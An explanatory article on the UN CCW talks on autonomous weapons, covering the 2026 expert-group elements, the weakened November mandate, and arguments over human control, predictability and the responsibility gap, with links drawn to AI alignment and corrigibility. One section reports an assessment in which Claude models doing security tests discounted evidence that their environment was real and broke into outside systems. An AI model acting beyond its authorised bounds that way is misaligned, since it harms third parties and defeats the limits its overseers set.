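# The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and what they mean for AI alignment and human oversight

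## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what have states agreed?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are discussions among governments about whether international law should restrict weapons that can find and attack targets without a further human decision. They began in 2014 at the United Nations in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At a Review Conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on these weapons. They agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be legally binding. A group of government experts is to report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026, citing Politico).

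Eleven weeks earlier, the expert group had adopted, also by consensus, a description of an autonomous weapon and a set of provisions that a future instrument might contain. Much of the argument about the year is about how to weigh that text against the November result.

An autonomous weapon, called a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS) in UN documents, can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to the use of both, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage.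 Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. Machines that select their own targets concern lawyers because all three rules require judgments about a particular place and moment.

In AI research, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can understand, direct, correct or stop such a system. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some of the oldest ones follow fixed rules.

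### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty whose restrictions are mostly in five protocols, on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States that want legal rules on autonomous weapons have mostly sought a sixth protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a single objection stops a decision. The Guardian noted that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A 2003 protocol does exist, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Governments keep negotiating there because Russia, the United States and China all belong, so any rule the CCW adopted would at least have passed without objection from the states most able to build the weapons.

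### From informal meetings to an agreed text

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Meetings followed every year from 2014, and in 2017 the parties turned them into a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Early on, the talks produced 11 guiding principles. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, highlighted the 2019 agreement that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". Such principles are not binding, and by the 2021 Review Conference some states had lost patience. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states, said the end of the group's work that year had "disappointed us deeply".

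In 2023, the GGE received a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Leaving the instrument's nature open let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same document. That same year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

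The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. The GGE spent 30 days of formal meetings on it, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. Small changes in wording affected which systems the text covered. In November 2024 the draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage", so a system had to do all three. That draft also included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", which gave any delegation leverage until the last evening.

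Several used it. The final session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. A United Nations transcript shows that in den Bosch, with the report unfinished, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially missing it. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Austria's delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

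### What the September elements contain

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, lists the report's contents by topic. The report's elements first characterize an autonomous weapon, then affirm that IHL applies to such weapons and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They require control and human judgment so that any use complies with the law. They also list measures to reduce risk at the various stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The final elements are measures on responsibility and accountability.

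Negotiators also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the terms "predictability" and "reliability", and narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL alone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on cuts. In its working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had proposed that a treaty ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners consider the lack of a rule on targeting people a major omission.

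Before the elements were adopted, Turkey's delegate told the meeting that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has. In Turkey's view, the references to control and human judgment add no standard beyond existing IHL. Other delegations don't have to accept this reading of the elements' legal weight, but the mandate's phrase "without prejudging its nature" makes it hard to refute.

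### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a weapon of this kind as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and must do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sub-paragraphs qualify this description, and in den Bosch read the group's understanding of them into the record.

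Once a sailor switches a ship's air-defence gun to automatic mode, it detects, selects and fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving the shot. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that such older systems cause less worry because the user is close by, can switch the weapon off, and sets it against a simple kind of target, projectiles in the sky. These features do not exclude the gun from paragraph 25. Its defensive purpose does not exclude it either, because the group considered and did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Shooting down a missile kills nobody, but the gun still seems to meet the phrase about loss of life if it could fire on a crewed aircraft in the same mode, even if its crew never uses it that way, because in den Bosch recorded that the words "is capable of" also govern the manner of engagement.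 Qualifying does not make the gun illegal, but it does mean that the other elements, on control and legal compliance, apply.

A drone that flies out to hunt armoured vehicles and chooses which one to strike is an easier case. Paragraph 25 treats attacks on a "specific group of targets" differently. When delegations asked what that meant, In den Bosch said it was a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still falls within the characterization. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability. A drone that can strike a designated column can often hunt for any tank in the area too, so it is not obvious when such a drone would fall outside the characterization.

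The quoted formula does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer's decision is a human intervention, however briefly or carelessly it is made. The most detailed agreed text on the subject therefore does not cover a use of AI in targeting that is already under way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that the earlier rolling text would also leave out such software, and gave Israel's reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza as an example. Some participants had argued that these systems raise similar concerns and belong within the group's remit.

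The exclusion may be less clear than it looks. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines a change in wording. Earlier drafts required the weapon and components to be "integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps. For instance, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts be "operating together". In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may analyse the data and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination counts as an autonomous weapon.

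The words "capable of" broaden the scope further. Sari argues that, read literally, they could cover a sensor or an analysis program simply because it could supply information for an autonomous attack. States might then have to review such equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons. On this reading, the same program could go from being a decision-support tool to being part of an autonomous weapon once someone removes the officer from the decision chain. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

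### What states wanted in November

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership. Midway through the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria had argued in September that rapid technical change leaves little time, that states need legal clarity, and that without common rules each state will apply the law in its own way. Its delegate added that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything the GGE had left open. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within one year.

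Russia accepts that IHL applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that human control helps ensure compliance. It concludes from this that no new law is needed. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. Russia also insisted that the CCW was the right place for the subject and that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions".

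The United States also regards existing law as sufficient, as Le Poidevin reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). It proposed at the conference five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Turkey said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one, and wanted assurance that nothing in that work would oblige states to share source code or training data.

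The positions of China and the United Kingdom were less clear. In September China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", reached by consensus, and did not commit to a position on a treaty. The United Kingdom praised the GGE report and wanted a mandate with broad support. But two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom had resisted binding rules in November, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Such positions are hard to see from outside because, under the consensus rule, no other state needs to object once Russia has.

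### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News covered in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegations continued informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the drafts that followed.

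| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with the alternatives in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
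| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The treaty's supporters made most of these concessions. European states were divided, as France had called for a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

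The change to the noun hurt the treaty's supporters more than the fight over the verb. A mandate can lead to a treaty without the word "negotiate". The UN General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the convention five years later. By 2:00 on Saturday, the draft on the screen still said "negotiate" but no longer provided for a binding text.

### A breakthrough or a failure

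Governments that ran the process called it a success. In den Bosch described the September elements as "a monumental result", and Sari considers the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough despite the doubts about paragraph 25. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the November conference, welcomed "a significant step forward", while the broadcaster swissinfo saw a minimal consensus. Stop Killer Robots spoke of the lowest common denominator. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW.

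The case for progress is stronger for September than for November. Even Human Rights Watch, which thought the elements had been badly weakened, judged them a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and Russia and the United States did not block them. The November mandate is a smaller gain. States had agreed in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they agreed to elaborate the instrument itself, but they still have not specified what kind of instrument it will be. If the experts produce a text by 2028, the parties will still need consensus to adopt it as a protocol, so any one of the 128 will be able to block it.

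## Are predictability and human control the same problem in Geneva as in AI alignment?

The problems overlap but are not the same. Diplomats in Geneva and alignment researchers both worry about machines that do things nobody foresaw or wanted. But international humanitarian law applies to what an attack does in a particular place, so an attack can break that law even when the weapon does exactly what its makers and users intended.

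### Two senses of predictability

Arthur Holland Michel separated two meanings of "predictable" in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A system is technically predictable if it performs in the field as it did in tests. It is operationally predictable if its users can anticipate what it will do on a given occasion. Holland Michel imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone never malfunctions, its operators can't predict which way it will turn, because they don't know the tunnels' layout.

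For a weapon, users also need to foresee what its attacks will do to the surroundings. This can depend heavily on where the weapon is used, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a weapon has a classifier, a program that sorts what its sensors pick up into targets and everything else. In both tests and the field, it detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. Among 10 targets and 990 other objects, it will flag on average 9.5 targets and 19.8 other objects, so about two thirds of what it flags is wrong. Among 10 targets and 10 other objects, it will flag on average 9.5 targets and 0.2 other objects, so only about 2% is wrong.

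This is why limits on area, duration and target type count as a form of control, even if nobody can intervene after launch. A smaller area contains fewer things to mistake for a target, and a shorter mission gives fewer of them time to enter. If the weapon in the first case keeps searching while another 990 harmless vehicles drive past, and no more targets arrive, about four fifths of its flags will be wrong. Restricting the weapon to objects that are hard to confuse with anything else, such as large radars, lowers the error rate. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, fewer than a tenth of the flags would be wrong, even with the original 990 harmless objects present.

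Target type also matters because some objects change status depending on how they are used. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon whose classifier recognised the bus perfectly could still attack a protected object. A tank's status is much less likely to change in this way, which is why the ICRC proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

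A 2020 joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC therefore treated limits on a weapon's use, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision as practical forms of control. But iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, pointed out in 2019 that predictability is a technical feature of a system, and that confining the system reduces harmful effects without making it more predictable. If fog or an unfamiliar vehicle raises the 2% to 10%, a commander who calculated with the old figure will be wrong in either place, though a small area will still limit the damage.

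### The argument over control

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the time delegations debated the subject on 1 September 2026, in den Bosch had proposed "control and human judgment" instead, with context in a separate paragraph. The United Nations speech-recognition transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows why delegations thought the word order mattered.

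Israel's delegate said that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept suggests that somebody must keep controlling the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment without continuous supervision, through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom supported the new order because it sees human mechanisms as only one part of how a state controls its armed forces and their equipment.

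Norway called the inversion "already a major concession". Pakistan objected that if "human" qualifies only "judgment", the text could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. The chair's proposal partly addressed this concern by adding a sentence saying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly".

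What people must be able to do once the weapon is running mattered more than the order of the words. Ireland had proposed that they "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore thought this would contradict the idea of autonomy and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably couldn't think or react fast enough to intervene meaningfully.

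Norway replied that the Irish wording does not demand constant control. If the law requires a new judgment at some point, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the system at that point. Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring a person to approve each shot, but a weaker one against Norway's reading. The crew of an air-defence gun may have no time to veto a shot at a missile, but they can take the gun out of automatic mode when they learn that an airliner is approaching.

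The ICRC's position fits the classifier example well. The ICRC told the meeting that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Israel and the ICRC thus agree that nobody needs to watch the machine all the time, but they disagree about how much a state must do instead. Israel wanted to introduce the list of control measures with "where appropriate" and treat its items as examples. The ICRC considers them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary.

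Pakistan pointed out another problem with the chair's draft, which allowed indirect control "provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. A state could determine this in good faith before launch and claim to have satisfied the paragraph, even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A careful commander may still have no way to stop a weapon when the situation changes.

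The adopted text keeps the inverted phrase. Before its adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### What negotiators deleted

The wording on predictability was newer than the wording on control. The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS did not contain the word "predictable", although it required those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate its effects. The July draft added the word, and the clause changed repeatedly over the next two months.

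| Version | Control | Behaviour and effects |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | People responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects |
| July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" | Adequately predictable and reliable; also traceable and explainable |
| Chair's suggestions, debated 1–2 September | "Control and human judgment" | All four terms, without "adequate", and covering effects as well as operation |
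| 3 September | Same phrase, with "as feasible" added to the paragraph on context | Predictable, reliable and traceable |
| Adopted text | Same phrase | None of the four terms; people can understand the use and anticipated effects |

The predictability clause was paragraph 39(c) in July, 40(c) in the chair's suggestions and 39(c) again on 3 September, so a paragraph number alone does not identify it.

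Pakistan made the fullest case for the four terms on the morning of 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript. It argued that if people must determine from an attack's anticipated effects that it will be lawful, they need a system that behaves predictably and consistently. It also argued that investigators need traceability and explainability to reconstruct what the system did and why after an attack. Russia, speaking earlier, had objected that nobody had made clear what the terms meant or how states would apply them. Its delegate offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them.

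Some states that accepted the terms also found them too absolute. Australia and Singapore wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon, and the United Kingdom asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable". The classifier example supports them, since an error rate that is tolerable in one place may be disastrous in another. The next day, with one day of the talks left, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions that might answer Russia's complaint. In the United Nations transcript, reliability is defined as the probability that a system functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to anticipate its outputs and behaviour under foreseeable conditions.

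The 3 September draft no longer included the word "explainable", and much of the rest was cut on the last day. On 26 September The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed, reported that US and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the report. The two delegations cut language on predictability, reliability and ethics in that session, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that each of the two had about 10 legal experts and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the pace of the changes. Tan adds that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, now under revision, contains provisions similar to several of those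 deleted.

The Post also reported that negotiators removed a provision requiring people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Taken literally, such a rule would exclude most weapons that paragraph 25 covers, because those weapons engage targets without human intervention. The closest wording in the December draft was looser. States were to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and a commander could make that assessment before launch. If the deleted provision came from this wording, negotiators removed an explicit duty to have a human assess legal obligations, which is weaker than a human veto over each target.

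The remaining requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, preserves more of the operational sense of predictability than of the technical one. A commander who sends the imaginary classifier into a crowded area without knowing its error rate does not understand the likely effects. In comments on an earlier draft, Stop Killer Robots argued that such understanding depends on predictability and reliability. A lawyer could therefore argue that the text still implies the deleted requirements. But states could more easily hold one another to an explicit requirement, and the adopted elements no longer contain one for how consistently a weapon must perform.

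### Tracking, tracing and alignment

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for human control, neither of which requires a person to control the system directly. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If enemy soldiers surrender, for example, the reason for attacking them disappears, and the system's behaviour should change. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

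Tracking is close to alignment. An alignment researcher who trains a system to pursue what its users intend, even in situations its training did not cover, is trying to make its behaviour follow human reasons. Tracing is more about people and institutions, because a perfectly aligned system could still belong to an army in which no officer understands it.

The two problems differ when the user intends something unlawful. If a commander orders a weapon to attack a market full of civilians and it does so precisely, the weapon is aligned with its user, but the attack is a war crime. Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean conformity with human values or the law, and a weapon aligned in that sense would refuse the order. But a weapon that can refuse orders is harder for its user to control, and its refusals may be mistaken. The December draft placed legal obligations on states,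 parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", so the commander could not have transferred the duty to refuse to the weapon.

A landmine is the opposite case. It has no goals that could be misaligned, and a good one is technically very predictable because it explodes when something presses on it hard enough. But the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step there in ten years. The mine also fails the tracking condition, since it responds to a child's foot as it does to a soldier's. Alignment research would not help, but a fence or a mechanism that disables the mine after a month would. The December draft applied similar remedies to autonomous weapons, with a defined perimeter to operate in and mechanisms for deactivation or self-destruction.

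Two of the draft's measures are related to what alignment researchers call corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. One required that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and the other that the system not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Israel objected to requiring human authorisation for every such change, because a lawful update might fall within limits people had already set. It wanted to rule out only changes that would violate IHL. That would not settle how anyone could tell, during an operation, whether a change the system had made to itself was lawful.

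### What current AI systems do with limits

Even if diplomats require a boundary or an off switch, engineers still have to build a system that respects it. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes failures of this kind in its Claude models. During security tests, the models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt to conceal it.

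The incidents show a weakness in relying on limits alone, although these models were not weapons and four incidents do not give a failure rate. The testers believed they had restricted the area of operation and did not know that the restriction had failed. A more cautious system might have stopped when the evidence no longer fitted its instructions. The equivalent for a weapon would be to stop when its surroundings no longer resemble what its commander described.

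Earlier in the year, Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as one reason that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons (quoted in Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). That objection might no longer apply as the systems improve. The ICRC's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is harder to answer with better engineering, because it is based partly on how others might acquire, modify or misuse the weapons.

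### Does a person in the loop solve the problem?

Anthropic's models were used in targeting despite its refusal. According to IANS, The Washington Post had earlier found that American forces picked out almost 1,000 targets with an Anthropic chatbot's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Several officers working in parallel would have had longer for each target, but the pace raises the question of how much a human decision adds when software has already made a recommendation.

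Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser appeared, and measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

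People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine, while those with a little more knowledge tended to follow it too readily. This bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected their choices. The participants were members of the public doing an exercise, so the results don't measure how often a trained officer under fire would accept a bad target.

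Governments favour training as a remedy. The December draft asked states to train personnel in the capabilities and limitations of autonomous functions, and to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". If the pattern holds among soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to accept the machine's mistakes, because they would know enough to trust it but too little to see where it fails.

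## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

The state that used the weapon is usually the easiest party to hold responsible in law, because its liability does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Commanders, programmers and manufacturers can be liable too. But most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and a commander whose weapon mistook an ambulance for an army truck may have had neither. Some philosophers think the problem is moral as well as legal, because nobody could fairly be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons.

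### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can describe how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the manual takes the blame. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do next. If it causes harm, the usual grounds for blaming either of them don't apply.

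Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by an AI system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine its choices. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander did not make the choice and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow draws on just war theory to argue that fighting justly requires somebody who can fairly answer for the people killed, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong even if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

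The premise about foresight is the weakest. People can be at fault for running a risk even if they don't foresee the particular harm, like a driver who sets off knowing that the brakes are failing. The commander in the earlier classifier example could not predict which of the 990 harmless objects the weapon would flag, but could work out that it would flag about 20 of them. A commander who launches a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is already at fault for launching it.

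That reply does not cover a case in which a careful commander uses a thoroughly tested weapon and it kills civilians anyway. Sparrow's critics can call this an accident, like a bomb whose guidance fails. Sparrow could answer that a bomb makes no choices. That argument is weak for a munition that only sorts sensor images, but somewhat stronger for an AI agent that pursues its goal in ways nobody expected.

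Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that commanders do have control over whether such weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Officers don't dictate every movement of their soldiers either. But the comparison is imperfect, because a soldier who shoots a prisoner is to blame as well as the officer. With a machine, the officer would have to bear all the blame.

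Few people dispute that punishing a machine is pointless, but a state or a company can still answer for a death by explaining it, paying compensation and withdrawing the weapon. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argued that designers and commanders can share the blame. The United Kingdom's delegate said in Geneva on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that looking for responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life risks missing controls applied elsewhere. But when blame is shared, a court may have no one to convict if ten people each contributed a small and excusable error.

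The last step of Sparrow's argument is also hard to defend. Armies already use weapons that occasionally fail through nobody's fault, and few just war theorists think this alone makes a war unjust. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a state should not choose weapons that make it systematically harder to find out who was at fault.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that prosecutors would struggle to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operators cannot understand, and that civil claims against programmers and developers also face legal obstacles. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), argued that an autonomous weapon could commit what looks like a serious war crime even though no person had the intent required for a conviction.

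Part of this gap in responsibility is older than autonomous weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military found that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and disciplined 16 of them, but said that no war crime had occurred because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Autonomy would make such cases more common if it made more wrongful attacks unintentional.

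### A strike on an ambulance

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its software finds something to attack. The commander has set it to destroy military vehicles within a ten-kilometre square for one hour. The drone classifies a clearly marked ambulance as an army truck and dives on it, killing the crew and a patient. The ambulance was doing nothing that would forfeit its legal protection.

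International criminal law applies to the commander. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical transports that display the protective emblem. A commander who expected the munition to hit only military vehicles had no such intent. The statute also treats awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events" as intent, but the usual reading requires near certainty, which is far more than a 2% chance.

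Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses the word "wilfully" for its gravest breaches, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read this to include recklessness. Under that standard, a commander who knew that a weapon's classifier confused ambulances with trucks, and launched the weapon beside a hospital anyway, could be guilty. Marta Bo examined in 2021 how far the ICC's crime of attacking civilians can cover such risk-taking, and the size of the legal gap depends largely on the answer. A merely careless commander would more likely face charges under national military law, such as dereliction of duty.

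Command responsibility does not fill the gap, because it covers only crimes committed by subordinates. A commander is liable for failing to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent those crimes, or for failing to punish them. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to International Humanitarian Law (IHL)* explains that prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control in practice, and that an organisational chart is not enough. Prosecutors generally start from the individual criminal act and work up the chain of command. In the ambulance case they have no criminal act to start from, because a munition cannot commit a crime. A general could still be liable for tolerating an operator who deliberately sent munitions after ambulances.

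A programmer who deliberately trained the classifier to treat ambulances as targets could be a party to the war crime. One who merely left ambulances out of the training data almost certainly could not, because the ICC statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A war crime also needs a connection to an armed conflict, and programmers may finish their work years before any war starts. The remaining option is the national law of negligence. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, a lawyer speaking for the group IHLYI reminded delegations that there are individuals behind the label "private sector" and asked them to consider the liability of those who design, program and test the weapons.

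The ICC cannot try the manufacturer because it tries only natural persons. The victims' families could sue the company under national product liability law for selling a defective classifier, but in the United States they would probably lose. Contractors have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts are also reluctant to hear claims that arise from combat. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992.

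Civilians harmed by AI may also have trouble holding its developers liable. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds fundamental gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

Under the law of state responsibility, the acts of a state's armed forces count as its own. If the attack broke IHL, the state owes reparation, even if every individual involved would be acquitted. But someone must still prove a breach. The legal test depends on the information reasonably available to the attackers, so the state could argue that its commander took all feasible precautions and that the strike was a tragic mistake. That defence might succeed if the munition had performed well in realistic tests. The families would also have difficulty suing, because foreign states generally enjoy immunity in national courts. Crootof proposes making states pay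 for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to give the families of the airliner's victims $61.8 million.

### The accountability paragraphs

The GGE on LAWS justified its 2019 principle on human responsibility by stating that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". By December 2025 it had drafted five paragraphs based on this idea. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible at all times. States would have to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. They would also have to suppress violations and maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

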